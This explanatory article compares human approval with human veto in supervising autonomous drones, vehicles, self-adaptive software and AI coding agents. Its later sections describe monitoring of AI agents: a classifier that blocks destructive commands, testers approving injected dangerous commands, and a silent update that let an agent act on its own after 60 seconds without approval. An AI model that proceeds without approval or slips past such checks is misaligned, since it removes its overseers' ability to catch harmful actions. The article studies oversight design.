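# Human-on-the-loop autonomous systems: how people supervise machines that make risky decisions

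## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

A human-on-the-loop system is a machine that makes and carries out its own decisions while a person, the supervisor, watches and can intervene by stopping it, correcting it or taking over. A human-in-the-loop system, by contrast, waits for a person's approval before it acts, and a human-out-of-the-loop system acts without anyone being able to intervene in time. Drones, cars, aircraft, weapons, rescue robots and software that reconfigures itself use these arrangements, often several within one machine. So do AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps.

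A river rescue illustrates the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop". *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes DroneResponse, a system then under development with emergency responders, including firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. Several camera drones search a river for someone in the water. Each drone runs an image-recognition model on its video and reports a possible victim when the model's confidence passes a set threshold. Suppose one drone reports a half-hidden shape near the bank that could be a person or a log. Flying lower would give a sharper picture but would put the drone among overhanging branches.

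If the mission requires approval, the drone sends its picture to the drone commander, who supervises the flight, and holds its height until an answer comes. If the commander spends forty seconds on the radio, the drone stays up for that long, and the current may carry the person out of view. If the commander has only a veto, the drone starts down at once, raises an alert and streams video, and a commander who notices the branches can call it back. But if the commander is on the radio for those forty seconds, the drone flies low with nobody checking it. Neither rule is the cautious one in every case, because a drowning person may not have time to wait for approval, and a drone that acts without it leaves less chance to catch a mistake.

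The choice is invented, but *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) does describe search drones that should fly lower and slower on their own when they detect rain, to keep their images usable. DroneResponse has the same two settings for tracking a victim. At low autonomy, the drone asks for confirmation before it starts to follow the victim. At higher autonomy, it follows, tells the other drones, and gets confirmation afterwards.

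The positions differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system does not act. With a human on the loop, the system acts, although the person could have prevented it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and the person could not have changed the action in time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the first two positions in causal terms. A person is in the loop if the decision process can produce no effective output without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces its output by default without her, but she can prevent, modify or override that output. They call the approval requirement a gate and the veto a switch.

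The loop is the control cycle in which a machine senses the state of the world, decides, acts, and then senses the state again after its action has changed it. As a rule of thumb, Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, recommend human approval for separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They recommend human supervision for work where a person might decide too slowly or where nobody needs to approve every step, and reserve full independence for places where regular communication is impossible.

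### From undersea arms to the 2009 flight plan

In the 1970s, divers were nearing the depths beyond which they risked their lives. Engineers built remotely operated arms for undersea work, but these were clumsy to steer by hand from the surface, through murky water and over a delayed link. A small computer could let the arm finish short tasks alone, such as taking a nut off a bolt, while a person watched, reprogrammed it or took back the controls. The engineers called this supervisory control. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) reproduce a drawing of it from that period. It shows a circuit between sensors and actuators, with an extension that passes through a human being. They think it may be one of the earliest pictures of a person in a loop.

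*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the field's scale of ten levels of automation. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) prints a later wording of the scale. The table condenses that version and sorts the levels by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the machine does | If the person does nothing | Position of the person |
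|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Gives no help, or offers all the options, a few, or one | No action | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Action | On the loop if the report comes while someone can still stop the action; otherwise out |
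| 8–9 | Acts, and reports only on request or at its own discretion | Action | Out of the loop, unless the person has another way of watching |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Action | Out of the loop |

Each level on the scale gives the machine more authority. Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6, which looks like one more increment, also reverses the effect of a person's silence. At level 5 the machine does not act without approval, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. The scale also leaves out two details that matter in practice: how long the person has to veto at level 6, and whether the report at level 7 arrives in time to be useful.

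Aviation researchers call the two sides of that step management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation may not act until the pilot has explicitly agreed; under management by exception, it can start actions on its own. Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to the factory management of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They quote Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that a manager should receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant has already marked whatever was unusually good or bad. Engineers applied the idea to machines in the 1970s, with a computer in the assistant's place. The supervisor of an automated system therefore shares the factory manager's weakness of learning about trouble through a filter that somebody else has set.

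Pilots, when asked, want to keep the gate. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots who strongly preferred management by consent and mostly gave control as the reason. Their preference moved toward management by exception under high time pressure, under heavy workload and for less critical tasks. That is understandable, but it has an awkward side. Time pressure and workload are the conditions in which a pilot has least attention left for watching what the automation does, so the pilots would accept a veto just when they were worst placed to use it. (The survey recorded what pilots wanted; how well people perform under each rule is a question for experiments.)

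The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) uses the phrase "on the loop". Its section on autonomy starts from the "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The planners expected computers to cut each cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. They also expected humans to be increasingly "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Commanders would set the degree of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase of a mission, and the people monitoring could still override the system instantly.

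Those two expectations do not fit together well, because a person cannot override a decision that takes a nanosecond. The person can still call off the mission or change the rules for later decisions, but is out of the loop for each individual one.

Besides speed, the Air Force hoped to gain a reduction in the number of pilots it needed. Deptula (2009), in *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a set of briefing slides from that July, equates supervisory control with "man on the loop". Fifty continuous patrols by Reaper drones, including aircraft in transit, needed 570 pilots, but only 250 if one pilot could fly up to four aircraft. The slides use a harbour as the model, where one operator for six cranes replaced four operators per crane. Supervisors have less time for each intervention when machines are faster, and must divide their attention further when fleets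 are larger.

AI agents have since brought several older meanings together. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces what people now ask of an agent's user to three fields. The duty to prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, the duty to authorise consequential actions comes from autonomous weapons, and the use of the user's responses as training material comes from machine learning. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of loop specifications, the written instructions under which coding agents work unattended, and finds human approval in 36 percent of them, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial, external or in a live system. Nearly all the professionals interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) regard approval as today's default, and they widely expect a move to supervision. One of them, speaking of the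 energy industry, described building confidence first and then incrementally releasing the human. The Air Force planners had written seventeen years earlier that trust in autonomous systems would develop incrementally.

### Where a supervisor attaches to self-adaptive software

Software engineering has a more detailed version of the drone's sense-decide-act loop. A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour to keep meeting its goals. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) divides such a system into two parts. The managed system does the job, such as collecting readings from battery-powered sensors around a building. The managing system monitors and adjusts how the job is done, for instance by changing the network's settings to make the batteries last longer.

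The managing system usually works as a cycle of four steps around a common store of knowledge:

- **Monitor:** collect data on the managed system and its surroundings.
- **Analyse:** judge whether a change is necessary and which options exist.
- **Plan:** work out how to carry out the best option.
- **Execute:** make the change.

The store holds models of the system and its environment that all four steps use. Engineers call the steps and the store together MAPE-K. In Mahdavi Hezavehi's account, a human in the loop helps carry out the steps, while a human on the loop observes the system and acts only when needed. If the system requires approval, the cycle stops between planning and execution until someone responds.

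A supervisor on the loop can intervene in more ways. She can halt the machine or replace its plan. She can also correct the information the machine uses, which is often better. In DroneResponse, a drone that has found a victim compares the rescue boat's expected arrival time with the time another drone would need to deliver a flotation device. If the crew knows that the boat will be late, they update the arrival time, and the drone then reaches a different decision by itself. A supervisor with only a stop button would have to notice the bad decision before she could intervene.

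Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, argue that people would become a bottleneck in industrial systems if they had to approve every plan, and report that practitioners prefer them as supervisors. The bottleneck argument is sound for systems that adapt faster than anyone can read their plans. The evidence for what practitioners prefer is weaker. The guidelines came out of workshops that used a survey of 113 practitioners. In the published tally of opportunities that practitioners saw for self-adaptation, human involvement accounts for 5 of 66 mentions, mostly about personalisation.

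### Hard cases

A person can approve a whole mission without approving any single shot, so whether they are "in the loop" depends on which decision is meant. In Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, British defence researchers use the example of a missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies an aircraft as hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates the interception. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of it for the guidance to the target. Similarly, an officer might send out a patrol of armed drones with permission to fire on anything that matches a description. She is in the loop for the mission. For each shot, she is on the loop if she learns of it while she can still call it off, and otherwise she is out of the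 loop.

*Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (2020) describes a milder case from rescue work, in which a drone switches itself to tracking and the incident commander then confirms the sighting and passes the information to a rescue team. The commander is on the loop for the tracking and in the loop for passing on the information, within the same minute and using the same video. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver must confirm every lane change, can override the choice of route, and cannot intervene in emergency braking because it happens too fast. If the driver can adjust how readily the brakes respond, they count this as a further, "anticipatory" form of being on the loop. On the test of doing nothing, the driver is still out of the loop for any particular emergency stop, whatever the setting. There is a case for their label, since the setting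 gives the driver real influence and the driver can revise it after seeing how the car behaves, but using the same label for a live veto and an earlier setting encourages people to count the setting as a veto.

The braking example leads to the veto that is too short to use. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment when stepping in no longer helps. Call it *W*. A veto is usable only if

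*t*(notice) + *t*(judge) + *t*(act) + *t*(respond) < *W*,

where the last term is the time the machine takes to obey. Suppose the drone announces its descent five seconds before it reaches the branches, and the commander needs two seconds to notice, four to judge the picture and one to press the button, with one more for the drone to stop. That makes eight. The interface has a veto button and the manual can truthfully mention it, but for this decision the commander is out of the loop. Whether someone is on the loop is thus partly a fact about people and their workload, and no wiring diagram will settle it.

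Some systems switch between "in the loop" and "on the loop" during a task. A commander in DroneResponse can revoke a drone's permission to track without confirmation when the weather is unlike anything in the vision model's training data, and can restore it to a drone that has been classifying objects accurately. The label therefore applies to one decision at one time, and calling the whole system "on the loop" describes at best its usual state. Switching is dangerous because a commander who believes the drone still needs approval will assume from its silence that it is waiting, even after it has started to descend.

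In the last case, a person approves everything unread. She is still in the loop, because the process stops without her click. Baum and Laux accept this and rightly conclude that being in the loop doesn't guarantee oversight, and that a well-prepared supervisor with a veto may protect people better than a clerk who approves everything. If the clerk leaves her desk, the machine halts, whereas a machine with an absent supervisor on the loop carries on. But her approval no longer involves any judgement. A supervisor who watches closely and never intervenes changes no outcome, but she is still doing her job, because she would have stopped a bad one.

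Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor altogether for decision systems because, they argue, it mixes two meanings of "loop". Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on information, normally without expecting action, while a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A system that scores loan applications, for example, has no such return path, so a vendor who advertises a human in its loop may be promising control when the person only receives information. They call this practice "humanwashing". Their criticism applies more to the slogan than to the underlying distinction between machines that act unless halted and machines that need a positive instruction. That distinction can apply to a loan system even without a control loop, and Wilson and colleagues list it among the things a designer must settle. They are right that other things matter too, including what the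 person can see and when.

### What makes a decision risky

A veto over trivial choices matters little. A risky decision is a choice with uncertain results, at least one of which is seriously harmful or hard to reverse. The usual first measure combines how likely each result is with how bad it would be. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected harm is

*R*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *h*(*o*),

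the probability of each outcome times its harm, summed over all of them. Safety engineers seldom have numbers good enough for the sum and use a grid instead, with classes of probability along one side and classes of severity along the other. Hobbs and Li set out the grids of the US military and of NASA. The top military class of severity, "catastrophic", includes death, permanent total disability and losses of 10 million dollars or more. The bottom class, "negligible", covers losses under 100,000 dollars.

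Suppose the drone above the river is worth 20,000 dollars and has a 2 percent chance of being wrecked if it descends, but a 10 percent chance of losing sight of someone who then drowns if it stays high. The first harm is negligible on the military scale and the second is catastrophic, so waiting is the riskier choice. Requiring approval makes waiting the default, even though the requirement looks like the careful option. The grids can also be too coarse to separate such chances. NASA's scale has five bands of twenty percentage points each, so both chances fall into the lowest, "not likely". The catastrophic-fault rate that civil avionics must meet, on the order of one in a billion, would fall there too.

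Reversibility determines how long a supervisor can still be useful. The military classes rate significant environmental damage as catastrophic if it is irreversible and one class lower if it is reversible, but reversibility matters for supervising other kinds of decisions too. If the drone follows a log by mistake, the commander can send it back to the search a minute later and lose only that minute, but if it drops its only flotation device in the wrong place, a correct judgement a minute later doesn't help. It therefore makes sense to supervise the steps that someone can undo and to require approval for those that nobody can, unless waiting for approval is itself the irreversible step.

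Software often leaves the person to weigh the risks. Mahdavi Hezavehi finds that most decision methods in self-adaptive systems compare options by their expected benefit, that some also include the cost of making the change, and that few estimate risk. Without a risk estimate, the supervisor may receive a top-ranked plan whose ranking doesn't account for what happens if the plan goes wrong.

A supervisor with a usable veto over a risky decision still faces four difficulties. First, people and machines may use the same term differently. "Clear" may mean an unobstructed flight path in the drone's software but a fully searched stretch of river to the commander. Second, the machine's confidence may be wrong, or it may be right but reach the supervisor in a form she cannot act on in the time she has. Third, a supervisor who trusts the machine too much lets its errors through, while one who trusts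 it too little keeps interrupting sound decisions. Fourth, goals can conflict, because an intervention that makes the search safer can also make it too slow to save anyone.

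## Approving actions compared with vetoing them

Requiring approval delays every action, including the good ones. Relying on a veto causes little delay, but it can lead to serious harm if the supervisor misses a problem or reacts too late. To choose between them, a designer needs to know how bad a mistake must be to justify the wait. A small expected-loss model shows what that depends on. Its numbers are invented, and only the way they interact matters.

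### An expected-loss model

Suppose a machine has chosen an action that might be harmful. The table lists the quantities needed to compare approving actions with vetoing them, with values for a search drone. The unit is one minute of lost search time.

| Symbol | Meaning | With approval | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* | Chance that the chosen action is harmful | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *H* | Harm if a harmful action goes ahead | varies | varies |
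| *M* | Cost of stopping a good action | 10 | 10 |
| *D* | Cost of the delay while the machine waits | 2 | none |
| *d* | Share of harmful actions the person recognises | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| *f* | Share of good actions the person stops by mistake | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| *r* | Chance that a veto arrives in time | not needed | 0.7 |

The detection rate *d* is higher under approval because somebody who has to answer a question looks at the action at least briefly. The false-stop rate *f* is higher for the same reason. Writing "in" for a person in the loop and "on" for a person on the loop, the expected losses per action are

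*L*(approval) = *q* × (1 − *d*ᵢₙ) × *H* + (1 − *q*) × *f*ᵢₙ × *M* + *D*

*L*(veto) = *q* × (1 − *d*ₒₙ × *r*) × *H* + (1 − *q*) × *f*ₒₙ × *r* × *M*

In each line, the first term is the harm from bad actions that go ahead, and the second is the loss from stopping good ones. The chance *r* appears twice in the second line because a late veto can't stop any action, good or bad.

With the values in the table, approval costs 0.004*H* + 2.98 and a veto costs 0.0116*H* + 0.343. The two are equal when *H* is about 347 minutes, or nearly six hours of searching. For smaller harms the veto is cheaper, and for larger ones approval is. In general the break-even harm is

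*H*\* = [*D* + (1 − *q*) × *M* × (*f*ᵢₙ − *f*ₒₙ × *r*)] / [*q* × (*d*ᵢₙ − *d*ₒₙ × *r*)].

If approvals become routine and the commander recognises only half of the harmful actions put to her, the break-even harm rises to about 1,650 minutes. Consider a crash that would ground the drone for a day, or 1,440 minutes. With an attentive commander, approval loses 8.7 minutes per action and a veto loses 17.0, so approval is clearly better. With a commander who has stopped reading closely, approval loses 17.4 minutes per action, so a veto is slightly better.

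| What changes | Break-even harm, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 347 |
| Approval becomes routine (*d*ᵢₙ = 0.5) | about 1,650 |
| Every veto arrives in time (*r* = 1) | about 620 |
| No veto arrives in time (*r* = 0) | about 186 |
| Waiting costs 20 minutes instead of 2 | about 2,720 |
| The machine errs once in 1,000 actions instead of once in 50 | about 6,970 |

Even if no veto arrives in time, approval isn't worthwhile for harms below 186 minutes, because the machine is right 98 times in 100 and every approval takes time. A more reliable machine also weakens the case for approval, except where the harm is very large. If *d*ᵢₙ falls as low as *d*ₒₙ × *r*, which is 0.42 here, there is no break-even point, because a person approving actions then stops no more errors than a person vetoing them, and approval still adds delay.

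The model leaves out a good deal. It treats detection as a fixed trait of the person, although each request leaves less attention for the next, and a commander with four drones must divide the same attention among them. It counts a late veto as worthless, although calling a drone back from the wrong field still has some value. It ranks the rules by their averages, so frequent small losses can count the same as a very rare disaster, which few safety authorities would accept. It also assumes that the supervisor is at her desk and that waiting loses a fixed number of minutes, which does not hold when someone is drowning.

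### Experiments with simulated drones

Nobody has measured all of these quantities for one system. Experimenters have compared the two rules more directly by having people supervise a few simulated vehicles and varying what the machine may do without approval.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated aircraft in a target-finding task. They compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, and varied the quality of the machine's advice. According to the summary by Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, management by consent clearly beat both alternatives, and the people using it knew best what was going on. A follow-up by Ruff and others two years later found no difference, so the earlier result is weak evidence for preferring approval in general.

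The next experiment came out nearly the other way round. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put twelve students, cadets and serving military personnel in charge of four simulated drones with orders to destroy a list of air-defence targets. Each person used one of four planning displays:

- **Table:** the schedule as text.
- **Timeline:** the same schedule as coloured bars.
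- **Timeline with advice:** the bars, plus predictions of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule.
- **Timeline with a veto:** the bars, but the drones armed and fired by themselves when the preset rules allowed it. A box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand, in which the person could stop the action.

With the first three displays, people armed and fired the weapons themselves. Everyone completed a calm session with 7 unexpected events and a busy session with 13, which often came two or three a minute.

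The display made no difference to the score in the calm session. In the busy session, people with the advice display scored significantly lower than everyone else, and the other groups did not differ significantly from one another. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a longer account of the same experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report that the veto group did best on several measures. Its members seemed to understand the current situation best because they had less to do, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. However, they also let their drones destroy more targets that they should have spared.

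Cummings and Mitchell attribute those errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's choice without looking for signs that it is wrong. They conclude that management by exception may be unacceptable where a mistaken action would be very harmful, such as firing a weapon, and is more suitable for reconnaissance. This matches what the model implies for a large *H*, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The twelve people hit eight wrong targets in total, seven of them in the busy session, and the differences between displays were not statistically significant. The group with the plain table had no automatic firing, yet it made more of these errors than the two middle groups. The errors arose when a chat message removed a target from the orders, and someone who overlooks that message will hit the target whether she fires by hand or lets the drone do it. The result does show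 that giving people 30 seconds to veto an action doesn't guarantee that they will check it.

The advice display's poor score is also weak evidence against requiring approval. Cummings and Mitchell treat the display as their version of management by consent and contrast its failure with Ruff's success, but its users were deciding whether to follow suggestions about the timetable, not whether to approve shots the machine proposed. They ran into trouble because the display drew their attention to distant bottlenecks that might never occur, and they created more work by repeatedly asking for their deadlines to be moved.

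### What people added to an automatic planner

Cummings, How and colleagues later studied a more useful question, what the person contributes, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. Their mission used two search aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed drone, which had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the work by auction. Each vehicle bid for tasks according to how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder took it. Dividing ten tasks among four vehicles took under a second.

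The supervisor could mark areas for the vehicles to search, change which tasks belonged in the plan, and use the planner to see what a change would do, but she did not steer the vehicles. Cummings and colleagues call this a human-on-the-loop experiment, but the label fits only part of it. The vehicles chose their own search paths without needing her approval, but she had to approve any new plan or weapon release. If she ignored a new plan, the vehicles kept following the old one.

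For comparison, one person played an obedient operator in 27 runs, accepting every plan, usually within half a second, and never asking for an extra search. The comparison therefore measures how much a human operator's judgement adds beyond the act of clicking to approve.

People who worked with the planner changed about 30 percent of its plans. When searching, they found up to 50 percent more targets than the obedient operator, and their lead was more than 20 percent whether the system offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They also covered up to 30 percent more area when plans came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when they came every 120. They made no measurable difference in tracking, since the planner alone already followed its targets 79 to 99 percent of the time. They also didn't destroy more hostile targets, because the planner positioned the armed drone well using simple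 rules.

The 50 percent figure, however, is based on only nine of the 31 participants. The other 22 ignored the planner's prompts or followed only some of them, and they performed significantly worse. The figure therefore describes what a cooperative minority can add to a planner, and an average over all participants would presumably be lower. Cummings and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who refused to cooperate with the automation made the whole system perform worse.

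### Why the results differ

The number of vehicles can't explain much here, because each of these experiments used about four. The experiments differed in how much the person had to do for each vehicle. Porat and colleagues tested experienced drone operators and concluded that one of them could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control only about three, where control meant managing the mission and the cameras. The number an operator could supervise also depended on the display. With a paper checklist and one aircraft on the screen at a time, five operators needed about five minutes to check each of five drones. When the screen showed all of the drones at once and marked abnormal values, the check took two minutes, even with ten drones. That study had only five participants, but the size of the effect suggests that the interface often sets the limit on fleet size.

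Time pressure mattered more. In the study by Cummings and Mitchell, the displays produced different results only in the busy session. One overloaded participant gave up on two drones for a while, handled the other two, and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes without noticing, and missed six. The successful participants in the planner experiment were busy only 44 percent of the time, which left them enough attention to notice a poor plan and act on it.

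The effect of the automation's quality depended on whether people could make up for its weaknesses. The auction planner looked only a few steps ahead because longer plans took too much computing, but people could see that a remote corner of the map was still unsearched and send a vehicle there. In the four-drone study, the machine's suggestions were also short-sighted, since solving one clash in the timetable could create another later. Fixing that meant managing several schedules at once, which people do badly.

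This suggests that requiring approval helps if the person knows something relevant that the machine doesn't and has time to use it when asked. Otherwise, it mainly adds delay.

### From approving to interrupting

Users of coding agents now choose between approving actions and vetoing them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with about 750 sessions.

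Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners check each step beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, users shift from in-the-loop to on-the-loop supervision as they gain experience.

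That reading is plausible, but interrupting an agent doesn't always mean catching a harmful action. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the rise from 5 to 9 percent may also be interruptions that replaced refusals at the approval prompt. A turn without an interruption looks the same in the records whether or not the user was watching. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, so the figures do not prove that experience changes users' habits.

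Human oversight was also less common on harder tasks. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Part of the reason is that complex tasks have more steps, and a two-minute wait for approval becomes intolerable when repeated two hundred times. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions were irreversible, so an agent that asked for approval only before those would seldom interrupt anyone.

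A designer can also change the rule without the user noticing. In July 2026, a new version of Claude Code gave people 60 seconds to answer the agent's questions before it went ahead on its own judgement. This moved users from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, points out that the release notes did not mention the change, and asks what happens to somebody who has stepped away or has several agents asking within the same minute. Users who did not know about the timer had no reason to hurry back. Anthropic reversed the change two days later, after a complaint that drew 143 comments.

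### How good is the approval?

The strongest argument for approval is that a person reviews each action before the machine takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tests that assumption. Users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, but most requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't reviewing them. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

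In the expected-loss model this puts *d*ᵢₙ at 0.136, far below the 0.42 at which approval stops being worthwhile. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 0.42 was invented, and someone who misses a dangerous command in a prompt might well miss it in a scrolling log. Approval could still beat a veto if the same people would stop fewer than one in seven dangerous commands in time when only watching. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful. But approval that catches 13.6 percent of dangerous commands is not reliable, and the decline during a session is a measured example of the model's "routine approval".

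Anthropic responded with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The user can interrupt, and the agent returns to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, so the classifier now approves ordinary actions while the person supervises from on the loop. The company had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and the tester study does not establish how often the classifier blocks good actions (*f* in the model). At one customer, about 10 percent of sessions included a block. Anthropic takes that as a sign that the classifier is doing useful work, but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

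### When the pair does better than either alone

Having both the person and the program check is a compromise that may not improve decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly when the task was to make a decision, while there were gains when the task was to create something. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the machine and to lose when the machine was better.

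Those experiments used older systems, but Anthropic's figures allow a similar comparison with a newer one. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused 6 of those. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with their average of 13.6 percent, so they did worse where a second check would have been useful. For this task, requiring human approval for every action would bring back the whole delay and improve detection by about half a percentage point.

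More expertise does not necessarily make people more independent of the machine. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The experimenters randomly assigned the agent an option to favour on one judgement call, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. Agreeing with the agent was not necessarily an error, because such questions often have more than one reasonable answer. But an approver who mostly adopts the option the machine favours is a poor safeguard when that option is wrong.

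People do reject an agent's proposals when asked about something they can judge. Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of its requests for permission but 39 percent of the plans it submits before starting work. Many of them probably rejected a plan because they wanted something else, not because it was dangerous. But users know what they want better than the agent does, which helps them judge a plan. Permission requests usually concern the effects of a technical command, which the agent may understand better than the user. Similarly, in the planner experiment, people improved the choice of where to search but not the tracking. This pattern favours asking people to approve the plan but only supervise most of the steps.

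For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. Under the model, this advice is sound if people read more carefully when more is at stake. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. The survey doesn't show whether knowledge makes people careless or heavy use increases both, but awareness of the danger evidently wasn't enough to make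 them read closely. The freedom that developers gave their agents also varied more between developers than between kinds of work, whereas under the model it should vary with the harm that each kind of work can do.

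## How a supervisor notices trouble and steps in

An intervention has five stages. The supervisor notices that something is wrong, works out what it means, decides what to do and acts, and then the machine needs time to respond. These stages took eight seconds in total for the drone commander who missed her five-second intervention window, although she was not especially slow at any of them.

Most measurements of these stages come from road vehicles. In a car with conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car alerts her to take over. Researchers use the term "time budget" for the time between that alert and the point where the automation reaches its limit, which is roughly the same as the intervention window.

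### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators, in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Take-over time ran from the car's request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry.

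The table shows how much each condition lengthened the average in studies that compared it directly with an alternative. The figures for visual-only requests, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Compared with | Added time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Request that is only visual | Request by sound or vibration | 1.41 |
| Long time budget | Short time budget | 1.35 |
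| Holding a device | Hands free | 1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 |
| First take-over | Second take-over | 1.00 |
| No request | Request | 0.58 |
| Other traffic | Empty road | 0.49 |
| Reading or watching, hands free | No other task | 0.29 |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so the 2.72 seconds partly reflects how hurried they felt. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones. The extra second drivers need for a first take-over matters in practice because a real emergency is usually the driver's first of that kind, whereas many experiments repeat the emergency.

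An average take-over time also doesn't show how long slow drivers need, and a time budget has to allow for them. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and notes that take-over times have a long tail. In one experiment it lists, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need about 8 seconds, which is longer than the 7-second budget common in experiments. On real roads, four manufacturers reported 1,143 take-overs with an average of only 1.14 seconds, but their drivers were probably test drivers who expected to intervene.

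Researchers recommend time budgets much longer than the take-over times they measure. Liang and colleagues found recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. In a 2024 experiment with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, drivers made their first input after 2.1 to 3.5 seconds on average, yet the experimenters recommended 15. The recommended budgets are longer because the measurement ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which she can make before she understands the traffic around her. That input is typically turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. Liang and colleagues call the time budget minus the take-over time the "takeover buffer", and they want it to be small but positive. If the request comes far too early, the driver may see nothing wrong and dismiss it as a false alarm.

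Take-over time also leaves out the last stage, the machine's response. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 91 metres in 2.72 seconds. It then needs roughly another 70 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

These experiments mostly tested people who knew that something would happen within the hour. A supervisor at work may wait for months.

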